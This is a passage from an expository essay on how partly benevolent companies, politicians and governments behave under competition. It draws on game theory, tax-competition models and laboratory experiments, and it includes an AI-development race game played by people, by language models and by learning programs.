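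Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1 per round, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets −1. If δ is 10%, neither player defects while more than 73 rounds remain, in any equilibrium that isn't worse for both players than another. In a game of 1,000 rounds, two selfish players would therefore cooperate for at least the first 927, or at least the first 297 if δ is 1%. They may cooperate for longer, because the limit is loose.

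Even if B knows that A is selfish, A still pretends to play tit-for-tat as long as A isn't sure that B knows. B pretends to be deceived, because the pretence benefits them both. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory by changing what subjects believed about their opponents. They report in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) that the subjects' responses strongly supported it.

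A tit-for-tat player reciprocates but doesn't necessarily give weight to the other player's payoff. Kreps and colleagues also consider a type that prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of a cooperator, which is closer to partial benevolence. With the payoffs above, a player with an α between 0.25 and 0.67 will cooperate with a cooperator but not with a defector. A small chance of this type can also sustain cooperation until the last few rounds, but only if each player thinks the other might be this type. If everyone knows that A is selfish, B expects A to defect in the last round, so even a benevolent B defects then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so neither player ever cooperates. Even when both players are uncertain about each other, some equilibria have no long-run cooperation.

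A player with a higher α, who cooperates whatever happens, does less to restrain a selfish rival, because the rival loses nothing by defecting. Selfish players hold back to avoid losing a partner's cooperation, so moderate benevolence can do more for restraint than unconditional benevolence.

In the arms race model, a government chooses once and can't respond if its trust proves misplaced. In the repeated game, a player who trusts too much loses one round and can then defend itself. Competitors who invest a little at a time and can see what the others are doing are closer to the repeated game. If one company could secretly build an unbeatable lead, its rivals are closer to the arms race model. Since cooperation in the repeated game fails near the end, rivals who expect a race to finish soon have less reason to appear cooperative.

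Two companies can also restrain themselves for long periods when each is certain of the other's motives. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can be enough. Years of mutual restraint therefore don't even show that either company thinks the other might be benevolent.

### Whether hidden benevolence survives competition

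If benevolent companies earn less than selfish ones, they may shrink, fail or change their management, until few are left. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which players act rationally on whatever preferences they have, and the preferences that bring the highest material payoffs become more common. Whether benevolence survives depends partly on whether rivals can see it.

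In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) find that the answer depends on whether the players' choices are strategic complements or substitutes. Konrad explains that players in their model can observe each other's types, and that altruism survives because of how others respond to it.

Two example markets show how the visibility of motives matters. In the first, A and B sell similar products and set prices, and each firm's sales are 1 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price. The second is the Cournot market from earlier, where the firms choose quantities. In both markets, production costs nothing and B is selfish. The table gives A's profit.

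| Market | A is selfish | A has an α of 0.5 and B knows | A has an α of 0.5 and B thinks A is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms set prices (complements) | 0.694 | 0.720 | 0.667 |
| Firms set quantities (substitutes) | 0.111 | 0.080 | 0.104 |

In the price-setting market, a benevolent A charges more to avoid taking B's customers. If B knows this, it also charges more, and A earns a higher profit than if it had been selfish, at customers' expense. If B doesn't know, it keeps its price the same and A loses profit. In the quantity-setting market, A produces less, and if B knows why, it takes advantage by producing more. A benevolent firm in that market does better by hiding its motives, but still not as well as a selfish firm.

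Hidden benevolence lowers A's profit in both markets, because A departs from its most profitable response and B can't react to a motive it doesn't know about. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) find more generally that when players meet at random and can't observe each other's preferences, evolution favours those who act in their own material interest.

Restraint can still survive when preferences are hidden, but any outcome that survives must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If every company in a stag hunt is already holding back, benevolent and selfish companies behave alike and earn the same, so competition doesn't remove either.

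Konrad's stable mixture of altruists and envious players is a partial exception. In his contest, the highest spender always wins and players cannot see each other's type. With a prize of 100 and an α of 0.5 for altruists and −0.5 for envious players, the population settles at half of each type. Spending averages 37.5 per player, and both types earn 12.5 on average. Among selfish players, spending would average 50 each and use up the whole prize, leaving average earnings of zero. But Konrad notes that selfish players can invade this mixed population. By his formulas, a selfish newcomer could spend 25, beat every altruist and earn 25 on average, twice what the others earn.

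Benevolent types do better if they tend to meet each other. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, surveys research on which preferences survive, including her own work with Jörgen Weibull. Alger and Weibull find that when preferences are private, evolution favours a mixture of self-interest and a kind of morality. The moral part consists of doing what would give the best material result if everybody else did the same. Its weight equals an index of how strongly matching brings similar types together. Random matching has an index of 0 and produces pure self-interest. An index of 0.5 puts half the weight on the moral goal, which is just enough for a player to return another's restraint in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0.

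This morality differs from a positive α because it depends on imagining that others copy one's choice rather than on caring what happens to them. Companies can also choose their partners more easily than they can choose their rivals. Like-minded firms may form research alliances, but anyone who can build the product can enter the race, so matching between similar types is probably weak among competitors.

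Selection takes time. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, ran simulations in which cooperation eventually died out but could first flourish for long periods. A race that lasts a few years may end before competition removes its benevolent participants, especially if wealthy owners cover their losses. But selection also affects who enters and who attracts investment, so it may begin before the race does.

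### What beliefs do on their own

In a stag hunt, companies' beliefs about each other's motives can matter more than the motives themselves. In the game where a racing company always gets 3, two companies with an α of 0.5 race and get 3 each if each thinks the other is only 40% likely to hold back. Two purely selfish companies hold back and get 4 each if each thinks the other is 80% likely to hold back. The selfish companies may be quite wrong about each other's motives, but their expectation of restraint is still correct because it leads both to hold back.

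Motives matter more in a contest. The table below separates the two effects in the lottery contest with a prize of 100. B is selfish and spends its equilibrium amount for the α it believes A has. A knows what B believes.

| A's real α | α that B believes A has | A spends | B spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 24.9 | 22.2 | 47.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.4 | 25 | 35.4 |
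| 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 |

Real benevolence that nobody knows about lowers total spending by 29%, while a false reputation for benevolence lowers it by 6%. In this kind of race, a company's good intentions have most of their effect even if it convinces nobody of them. A false reputation still raises A's expected payoff from 25 to 27.9, so selfish companies have a reason to seek one.

A reputation for benevolence can also make a rival more aggressive, as it does in the Cournot market. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that a conflict has strategic complements if fighting causes small losses and moving first is a large advantage, and strategic substitutes otherwise. With substitutes, a benevolent company may want its rival to think it is selfish.

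## Models of partly public-spirited politicians and governments

In politics, as in a race, people have to guess each other's motives. Besley notes in *Principled Agents?* that most economic analyses of government fall into two camps. One treats government as a force for the public good. The other, which includes the economist James Buchanan, assumes that politicians pursue their own interests and that only better rules can improve their conduct. Models of mixed motives lie between the two. An important difference from the models of races is that voters can usually remove an official who disappoints them.

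### Behaving well to win re-election

In *Paying Politicians*, Besley describes two types of political agent, meaning office-holders who act on voters' behalf. Congruent officials share the voters' aims, while dissonant officials receive a private gain, such as a bribe, from choosing a policy that voters would not want. Voters cannot observe an official's motives. Only the official knows in advance which policy is right, but voters find out afterwards whether they have benefited.

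In the simplest version there are two terms with an election between them. A dissonant official in the second term has nothing more to gain from voters and takes the private benefit. In the first term, taking a private benefit of r means losing the election. Behaving well means winning it, and a second term is worth E, the pay and prestige of office, plus μ, the average private benefit to be had there. If β is the value today of a unit of benefit next term, a dissonant official behaves well when

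r ≤ β(μ + E)

Suppose r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so that μ is 50, and suppose β is 0.8 and E is 25. The cutoff is 0.8 × 75 = 60, so dissonant officials behave well 60% of the time in their first term. If 40% of officials are congruent, the chance that voters get the right policy is:

| | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| One official serves both terms, no election | 40% | 40% |
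| Election, E = 0 | 64% | 54% |
| Election, E = 25 | 76% | 50% |
| Election, E = 50 | 88% | 45% |

The improvement in the first term comes from discipline, since dissonant officials are imitating congruent ones, and the improvement in the second comes from selection. At an E of 25, 53% of the officials who behaved well are congruent, compared with 40% of newcomers, so voters gain by keeping them. The two effects work against each other because a more valuable office makes more dissonant officials behave well, and voters can then infer less from good behaviour about who is congruent. Besley finds that discipline matters more in his model, so voters gain overall when office becomes more valuable.

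Discipline also depends on voters wanting to re-elect officials who behave well. If elections continue indefinitely, a newcomer also has a first term in which to behave well. At an E of 25, the newcomer would choose the right policy 76% of the time and the re-elected official only 53%. Voters would then rather replace everybody, and dissonant officials who expected this would have no reason to behave. Besley's equilibrium requires a re-elected official to be more likely than a newcomer to choose the right policy. At an E of 0, this means at least 44% of potential officials must be congruent.

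Without the election, conduct depends only on the mix of types. Besley's officials are either wholly congruent or wholly dissonant, but the model can easily include one who puts a weight of α on the voters' benefit. If the right policy is worth 100 to voters, an official with an α of 0.3 chooses it in the last term whenever r is below 30, which is 30% of the time, while an official with an α of 0 never chooses it. The same selfish official would choose it 60% of the time when facing an election at an E of 25, so in this example the prospect of re-election improves conduct more than a moderate amount of benevolence does. Term limits let researchers look for this difference in real governors.

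Besley also considers who stands for office. Dissonant people expect private benefits on top of the salary, which makes them keener to stand than congruent people. Higher pay therefore improves the pool of candidates by attracting congruent people who would otherwise not stand. The opposite can happen if congruent people love public service so much that they would stand even for very low pay, because a higher salary then mostly attracts dissonant people.

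### Good officials who make bad choices

Besley's congruent officials always do what is best for voters. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole show that congruent officials may not do what is best if voters can't tell a good policy from a bad one before the election.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, voters think one of two policies is more likely to be right, and the official knows which one is. Suppose the popular policy is right 60% of the time and 80% of officials are congruent. An official gets 10 from choosing the policy she believes in and 5 from being in office, and she values next term's benefits at 90% of this term's. Re-election is then worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 to her, more than the 10 she would get from following her own judgement now. So every official, congruent or not, chooses the popular policy. Voters get the right policy 60% of the time and learn nothing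 about the official. An official they could not dismiss, whom Maskin and Tirole call a judge, would choose the right policy 80% of the time.

This result depends on what the official cares about. In Maskin and Tirole's model she wants a legacy, so she gets the 10 only if she makes the choice herself. They point out that she is less tempted to pander if she also benefits when a successor makes it. Suppose a congruent official values the right policy at 10 whoever chooses it. If she loses office, the 80% chance of a congruent successor is still worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 to her. Staying in office then adds only 6.3, which is less than the 10 she gets from the right policy now, so she chooses that policy even if she loses the election as a result.

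Faster feedback also reduces pandering. In the original example, both types of official choose the right policy if voters have at least a 74% chance of learning before the election whether it was right. If the chance is below 13%, universal pandering remains an equilibrium. In between, congruent officials follow their own judgement and dissonant ones sometimes imitate them. Pandering is therefore most likely for decisions whose consequences appear late.

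Pandering can also raise spending directly. In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, Maskin and Tirole study officials who spend money on particular groups to show that they share those groups' concerns. If voters can't see how this affects the deficit, an official who faces re-election runs a larger deficit than one who doesn't. If the deficit is visible and voters are unsure how much the official likes to spend, the election may instead make her more careful about spending.

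An adviser who neither holds nor wants office can face the same problem. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers a decision maker who relies on an expert. A good expert wants what the decision maker wants, while a biased one always wants more of something, such as spending on a programme that benefits a special interest. Biased experts recommend higher spending more often, so anyone who recommends it looks more likely to be biased, even if events later show that the recommendation was correct.

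Suppose the expert's evidence is right 90% of the time, and high and low spending are equally likely to be best. A good expert tells the truth in the last decision they face together. If the decision maker thinks the expert is 50% likely to be good, her recommendation to spend more makes him 63% confident that more is needed, compared with 83% if he thinks she is 90% likely to be good. A good expert wants him to trust her future advice more, so if the later decisions matter enough, she recommends less spending now even when her evidence favours more. The decision maker can work this out, so he ignores her, and neither benefits from what she knows.

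The adviser in Morris's model isn't fully truthful because she cares about future decisions, not because she is vain or has a career to protect. The more weight she gives those decisions, the worse her present advice becomes. Morris also finds that reputation has benefits, since it restrains biased experts and helps the decision maker identify them. Any of these effects can be the largest.

Coate and Morris (1995) find that self-interested politicians may use inefficient methods to favour special interests when voters are unsure about both the politician's motives and the policy's effects. Suppose a politician wants to give a construction company 10 million. Giving it the money directly would cost taxpayers 10 million and reveal the motive. A bridge that costs 40 million, earns the company 10 million and is worth 15 million to the public would leave taxpayers 25 million worse off, but voters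 might believe it was worth building. This also hurts honest politicians, because voters who know about such schemes have reason to distrust someone proposing a useful bridge.

According to *Ideologues or Pragmatists* (2023), voters who lack expertise may do better with an ideologue than with a pragmatist, whose preferences depend on circumstances. This can be true even if the pragmatist's preferences are almost identical to the voters' own.

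### A government that puts a price on public welfare

Officials in these models hide their motives from voters. Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, instead model a government with openly mixed motives. It values both the campaign contributions it receives from industries and the welfare of voters, and industries bid for protection from imports. In the usual notation, the government maximises

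contributions + *a* × public welfare

This is the formula for partial benevolence, with *a* as the weight, except that *a* can be greater than 1.

Suppose a tariff of t% earns an industry 10t million and costs everyone else 10t + 2t² million. The net public loss is 2t² million, so the government needs a contribution of at least *a* × 2t² million to agree to the tariff. After paying that minimum contribution, the industry is best off with a tariff of 2.5/*a* percent, which is 2.5% when *a* is 1, 0.5% when it is 5 and 0.05% when it is 50. Doubling *a*, the government's benevolence, halves the tariff, but as in a contest, no level of benevolence eliminates it, because the net loss from a very small tariff is tiny compared with the industry's gain.

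*Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation* (Goldberg and Maggi, 1997) uses American trade protection in 1983 to estimate how much weight the government gave public welfare relative to contributions. The pattern of protection across industries was consistent with the model's basic predictions. The estimated weight on public welfare was between 50 and 88 times the weight on contributions, which is at least 0.98 if the two weights add up to 1.

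They found this estimate surprisingly high, and it is hard to accept as a measure of politicians' motives. It is high because protection was low relative to what industries would have gained from more of it. If something outside the model also kept protection low, the estimate would overstate politicians' concern for the public.

Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, simulated a simpler world in which organised industries receive protection when imports surge, then applied the standard estimation method to the simulated data. The estimates looked consistent with Grossman and Helpman's model, although that model had not generated the data. Passing the standard test is therefore weaker evidence for the model than economists had thought, and gives less reason to treat the estimated weight as a real preference. Ethier, in *Selling 'Protection For Sale'*,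 questions the relevance of the wider theory of trade policy to which the model belongs.

### Competition between governments with mixed motives

The government in Grossman and Helpman's model does not compete with other governments. When governments compete for mobile capital, such as factories that can move abroad, each has a reason to keep its taxes below its neighbours'. This leaves benevolent governments with too little money for public services, but it may be good for citizens if their governments would waste the money. *Tax competition and Leviathan* (Edwards and Keen, 1996) analyses governments that are partly benevolent and partly wasteful.

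In *Does tax competition tame the Leviathan?*, Brülhart and Jametti (2019) explain that whether competition helps citizens depends on two quantities. The first is the marginal excess burden of taxation, the loss from raising a little more tax, beyond the money raised. For a government competing alone, much of that loss comes from capital leaving. The second is the government's marginal ability to divert revenue, the share of a little extra revenue that it can take for its own uses.

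A simplified example shows why to compare these terms. Suppose a small tax increase would raise 100 if no capital moved, but capital worth 20 in revenue leaves, so the government collects only 80. It stops raising taxes when the public services funded by that 80 are worth 100 to citizens, or 1.25 per unit. A partly self-serving government stops at the same point, because it divides its budget so that the last unit spent on itself is worth as much to it as the last unit spent on services.

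Now suppose all governments raise the tax together. Capital has nowhere to go, and each government collects the full 100.

| Share of the extra 100 that the government diverts | Value of the extra services to citizens | Citizens' gain from raising taxes together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | +25 |
| 10% | 112.5 | +12.5 |
| 20% | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | 87.5 | −12.5 |

Competition prevents this joint increase. It therefore harms citizens if the government would divert less than 20% of the extra revenue, and helps them if it would divert more. This threshold is the share of the extra revenue that a government acting alone loses when capital leaves. Partial benevolence affects whether competition helps or harms citizens only by changing how much the government diverts.

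The effect of competition on citizens depends on the share of the extra revenue that a government diverts, which can differ from the share it diverts of its whole budget. A government that takes a fixed 50 for itself and spends everything above that on services diverts none of the extra 100, so competition harms its citizens even though the government is plainly self-serving. *Welfare effects of tax competition* makes a similar point about politicians who care little about future office. They take more for themselves, and citizens benefit from mobile capital if it reduces the amount taken.

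Besley and Smart's *Does Tax Competition Raise Voter Welfare?* models competition for mobile resources when voters can't distinguish self-interested politicians from those who maximise public welfare. In this model, competition has both advantages and disadvantages for voters.

Brülhart and Jametti point out that competition can lower taxes whether governments are benevolent or greedy, so a fall in taxes can't show that competition is restraining greed. They looked for a clearer test in Switzerland, where some municipalities decide tax matters by direct democracy and others delegate more to officials. They treated direct democracy as a sign of more benevolent government.

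Small municipalities face more competition for taxpayers, but they also bear less of the cost when their taxes shrink the revenue of the canton, the larger region that taxes the same people. The second effect pushes taxes up. Among the direct democracies, smaller municipalities set higher tax rates. Where officials had more power, this relationship disappeared, which Brülhart and Jametti interpret as competition restraining governments that would otherwise have taxed too much. However, they measure how much control voters have, so a selfish official whom voters control closely would also count as benevolent. This makes the result better evidence about whose interests governments serve than about what officials want.

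### From governments to competing investors

In a race between companies, shareholders and boards, rather than voters, can dismiss a chief executive, and they have reason to judge the executive by what the company does for its owners. The threat of dismissal therefore pushes a self-interested executive towards winning, and it may push a benevolent one the same way. On harm to outsiders, the executive is more like an official in a last term, whose conduct depends on personal motives. Unlike that official, the executive also has to consider what a rival will do, so a positive α may still have no effect.

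Selection is weaker in a race for a similar reason. Voters can remove an official who has harmed them and use what they learned to choose the next one. A race rewards whoever finishes first, and outsiders may discover how careful the winner was only after the technology is in use. Besley's concern about who stands for office still applies to races. People who expect private benefits from winning have an extra reason to enter, and people with strong public motives may enter for little money, especially if they think their own product is safer.

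Companies can pander to several audiences, including customers and investors. Suppose a developer can spend 10 million on a safety feature that customers notice or on testing that would prevent more harm but outsiders can't assess. A developer that depends on its customers' approval may choose the feature even if it cares about the harm. By Maskin and Tirole's reasoning, this is most likely when accidents are rare and happen late, because customers then learn too slowly which choice was better. The effect on total investment depends on the audience. Investors who want rapid progress push a benevolent company to spend more, and customers who want caution push a selfish one to spend less.

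Edwards and Keen's comparison applies to agreements between rivals. A common rule on research spending would relieve every company of competitive pressure at once, as a joint tax increase does for governments. If the danger comes from speed, outsiders benefit from the slower pace even if the companies keep the money they save. In an ordinary market, the same agreement would mainly raise prices and harm customers.

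## Experiments with people and with learning programs

Every result so far depends on an assumed α. Experimenters can instead observe what people do when paid to compete. In most of these experiments nothing stops a player from spending freely or doing harm, though a rival may retaliate.

### Spending in contests

The lottery contest is easy to run in a laboratory for real money. With a prize of 100, two selfish players should again spend 25 each. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments and found spending a median of 72% above the selfish prediction, which would be about 43 each in the two-player example.

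If α were the only reason for the excess, it would have to be about −0.72, meaning a player would value a rival's loss of £1 as much as a gain of 72p for themselves. It is hard to believe that players are that spiteful. People also make mistakes and misjudge their chances, and some like winning. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, roughly four in ten participants spent money to win a prize worth nothing.

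In *The Appearance of Homo Rivalis*, Herrmann and Orzen (2008) looked for spite directly. They concluded that it drives much of the overspending, and that a contest can displace the cooperative preferences people show in a prisoner's dilemma. Edgeworth suspected something similar when he limited effective sympathy to people's calmer moments. The contest formula may still be right, but a person's α in a contest could be well below their α in a friendlier game. A person's measured willingness to cooperate is therefore a poor basis for predicting that they will spend less against a rival.

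### Markets in which a sale harms somebody else

Contest spending hurts the rival, whereas *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) studied harm to a third party, a laboratory mouse. People deciding alone could take €10 and let the mouse die, or give up the money and save it, and 46% took the money. In a two-person market, a seller and a buyer could share €20 if they agreed on a price, but the mouse then died. In that market, 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less, compared with 76% in a larger market with several buyers and sellers.

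Traders shared responsibility with a partner, saw what other people were doing and had repeated chances to give in, while people deciding alone chose only once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, repeated the experiment with these differences in mind and attributed the erosion of moral values to repetition, not to trading. A company that reconsiders an expensive safety test every quarter may therefore eventually drop it, even without a competitor.

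In *Do Markets Foster Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up product markets in which the cheaper way of producing hurt a third party. Many Swiss sellers and buyers chose the harmless product despite its higher cost, and they generally still did when competition among sellers increased. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory allows for that result. But people in these markets showed less concern for the third party than people making a comparable choice alone. Swiss and Chinese participants showed similar concern outside the market, yet harmful production was more common in the Chinese markets. As with contests, knowing how much people cared in one setting was not enough to predict how they would compete in another.

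Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, tested the replacement argument by giving people a selfish option that somebody else could take if they refused it. Participants were more inclined to act selfishly in that situation, but only when no social norm condemned the selfish act.

That pattern is hard to explain with α alone, because α gives no reason to refuse when a replacement is certain. The people who refused anyway acted more like the dutiful company described at the beginning.

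How far these results generalise is uncertain. For *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They received 95 designs, picked 45 at random and assigned 18,123 people among them. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, but the true effect varied considerably between designs, by about 1.6 times the typical statistical error in a single design's estimate. A striking result from one experiment, such as the 72% of sellers willing to let a mouse die, may therefore depend heavily on the design.

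### Coordination in groups

A minimum-effort game is a group version of the stag hunt in which each player chooses how hard to work and everyone's reward depends on whoever works least. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 people played it repeatedly. The lowest effort in each group soon fell to the minimum, although everyone would have earned more if all had chosen the maximum. Pairs who kept playing together usually did much better.

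Group size matters because one player who holds back out of doubt is enough to waste everyone else's effort. Suppose an extra unit of effort costs a player 1 and pays every player 2 if everyone in the group contributes it. The table shows how likely each other player must be to contribute the extra unit for it to be worthwhile, if the others decide independently.

| Players | Selfish player | Player with an α of 0.5 towards each of the others |
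|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 84% | 64% |
| 15 | 95% | 82% |

At every group size, a benevolent player needs less confidence in each partner than a selfish one does, but a benevolent player in a group of 15 still needs more than a selfish player in a pair.

Chen and Chen (2011), in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, tested whether caring more about the other players helps people reach a high-effort equilibrium. They gave some participants a strong sense of belonging to the same group, which in their model raises the weight on fellow members' payoffs. These participants learned to reach the high-effort equilibrium without any punishment, under payoffs that led people without a group identity to the low-effort one. This is among the better experimental evidence that a higher α can change an outcome, but the participants had come to see each other as partners,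 and companies in a race have more reason to see each other as outsiders.

### The AI race as a game

In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) proposed a model of AI development that experimenters later turned into a game. Developers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe work is s times as fast but carries a probability p of a setback that destroys the developer's gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more rather than calculate an equilibrium, so successful strategies spread through the population.

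Suppose the prize is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. Two unsafe developers share the prize s times sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s

An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, however, so safe work needs a larger risk to spread. In a population divided equally between the two, it earns more only if

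p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all developers would do better if everyone worked safely, but developers who copy successful ones move towards unsafe work. If they judged success by α-weighted payoffs with α = 0.5, the upper threshold would fall to 60%, so partial benevolence would narrow the 45-point gap by 18 points.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a two-person version online. They recruited 471 participants, and 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on a separate gamble.

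Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player also earned 1 point per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

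Players who chose Unsafe also risked a setback that wiped out all their own earnings from the race. The risk was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback.

These rules reward being slightly ahead. The table gives expected points in a race of nine rounds against a rival who always plays Safe.

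| A's choices | A's points, maximum risk 60% | A's points, maximum risk 90% | Rival's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe every time | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 103 | 99 | 8.6 |
| Unsafe every time | 49 | 12 | 5.4 |

Playing Unsafe every time is worse than never playing it, but one unsafe step is enough to win the whole prize and adds only 7 or 10 percentage points of risk. However, players don't know when the race will end, and a rival who sees the unsafe step can respond with another.

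If the rival always plays Safe and the maximum risk is 60%, A gains about 44 points by taking the single unsafe step and the rival loses about 50, so A would need an α of at least 0.87 to refrain. At a maximum risk of 90%, A would need at least 0.80. Most of one player's gain is the other's loss, so partial benevolence can't easily outweigh the temptation.

### How people played

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. They had also expected attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but these attitudes did not predict it.

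The first null result may have occurred because, as the table above shows, raising the maximum from 60% to 90% barely changes the value of a single unsafe step. There was less Unsafe play at both 60% and 90% than at 10%, a condition the researchers added after seeing the first results.

The rival's previous move was a better predictor of a player's choice. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, in a regression that controlled for the player's own last move and position in the race. People who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

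The researchers didn't plan these analyses and caution against reading them as cause and effect. In another regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the rival's estimated influence is considerably weaker and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is even weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was significant in one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Overall, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, as expected when players get ahead by taking unsafe steps.

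To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's previous move. When payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread, the model favours always Unsafe at 10%, opening with Unsafe and then copying at 60%, and opening with Safe and then copying at 90%. People's actual behaviour changed much less. The model fits best when payoffs have very little influence on which strategies spread and random changes are common, so the fit does little to explain why people acted as they did.

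The experiment bears on a narrow question that the models of hidden motives left open, whether people treat a rival's recklessness as a reason for their own. Many of them probably do, and if so, a benevolent player's restraint could also lead others to show restraint. But the experiment does not measure how much participants cared about each other, and concern for the public gives nobody a reason to play Safe, because an accident hurts only the player who took the risk. Players even earn more per round when both play Unsafe than when both play Safe.

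### How language models played

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with large language models, which are AI systems that generate text. Before each choice, the models received the rules and the state of the race in words. Copies of the same model played each other. The paper compared the models with the participants in an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, who both contributed to the paper.

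| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

People and the language models differed more in their sequences of play than in their averages. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people. All of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two of these patterns, both starting with a round in which each side chose Safe, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost exactly, but just over half of its sequences fitted none of the common patterns.

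The models also differed in what they responded to. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The best predictor was the distance between the two players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models. The maximum risk had mattered little to people once the race was under way.

A low rate of Unsafe choices could come from misunderstanding the game or from the word "safe" itself, rather than from concern for anyone. Pham and colleagues checked understanding most thoroughly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the Claude and Gemini systems. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. When the researchers replaced the two choices with the letters P and Q, its behaviour depended on which letter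 meant Safe, although the game was the same. The larger models may understand the race far better, but their choices alone can't establish that.

Instructions about character had a large effect on GPT-5-nano, although people's measured attitudes to risk had not predicted their choices in the two-player race. When it was leading in races with three to five players, the model chose Unsafe 20% of the time with no assigned personality, 6% when described as a cautious executive, and 63% when described as a risk-taking one. How an AI system competes on somebody's behalf may therefore depend heavily on the personality that person gives it, whatever motives its developer intended.

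### One benevolent learner in a stag hunt

Before language models, researchers studied these questions with programs that started with no information about a game and learned from rewards. The designer specifies such a program's motive exactly, and so can change α while holding everything else fixed.

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) compared selfish programs with programs that valued a partner's reward as much as their own (α = 1). In their basic game, hunting the stag together pays 2, foraging pays 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone pays less than foraging, by an amount they varied. An α of 1 halves the belief threshold in this game, for instance from 75% to 37.5% when hunting alone pays −2.

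The more dangerous it was to hunt alone, the more often pairs of selfish programs settled on foraging. Making both programs benevolent helped them settle on hunting the stag, and making only one benevolent worked almost as well. In the earlier one-shot example, a benevolent hunter paired with a selfish one got nothing, but here the game is repeated. As the benevolent program keeps hunting, its selfish partner learns from the rewards to hunt too. The benevolent program can even end up earning more than if it had been selfish.

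The effect was weaker with more players. When five programs played in a star-shaped network, with one at the centre connected to all the others and the rest connected only to it, a benevolent program at the centre greatly improved the chance that everybody would hunt. A single benevolent program had little influence when every program was connected to every other. In a five-player minimum-effort game, the players coordinated poorly even when all of them were benevolent, much as the belief thresholds for larger groups would suggest.

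Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried games in which programs moved around a grid. In one, picking a young plant gave 1 point to the picker, while picking a ripe one gave both players 2 points. One benevolent program could help there, because a selfish partner often came across ripe plants by chance and learned that waiting earned more points. One benevolent program helped much less in a game with a moving stag that chased the nearest player. A program exploring at random usually met the stag alone, lost points and learned to stay away, so its partner never learned the value of hunting together.

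Peysakhovich and Lerer note that a benevolent program would do better to be selfish if its partner won't adapt, and that in a prisoner's dilemma the partner may exploit it. A rival company that has already committed its budget for three years would be slow to adapt.

### Moderate and strong concern in larger groups

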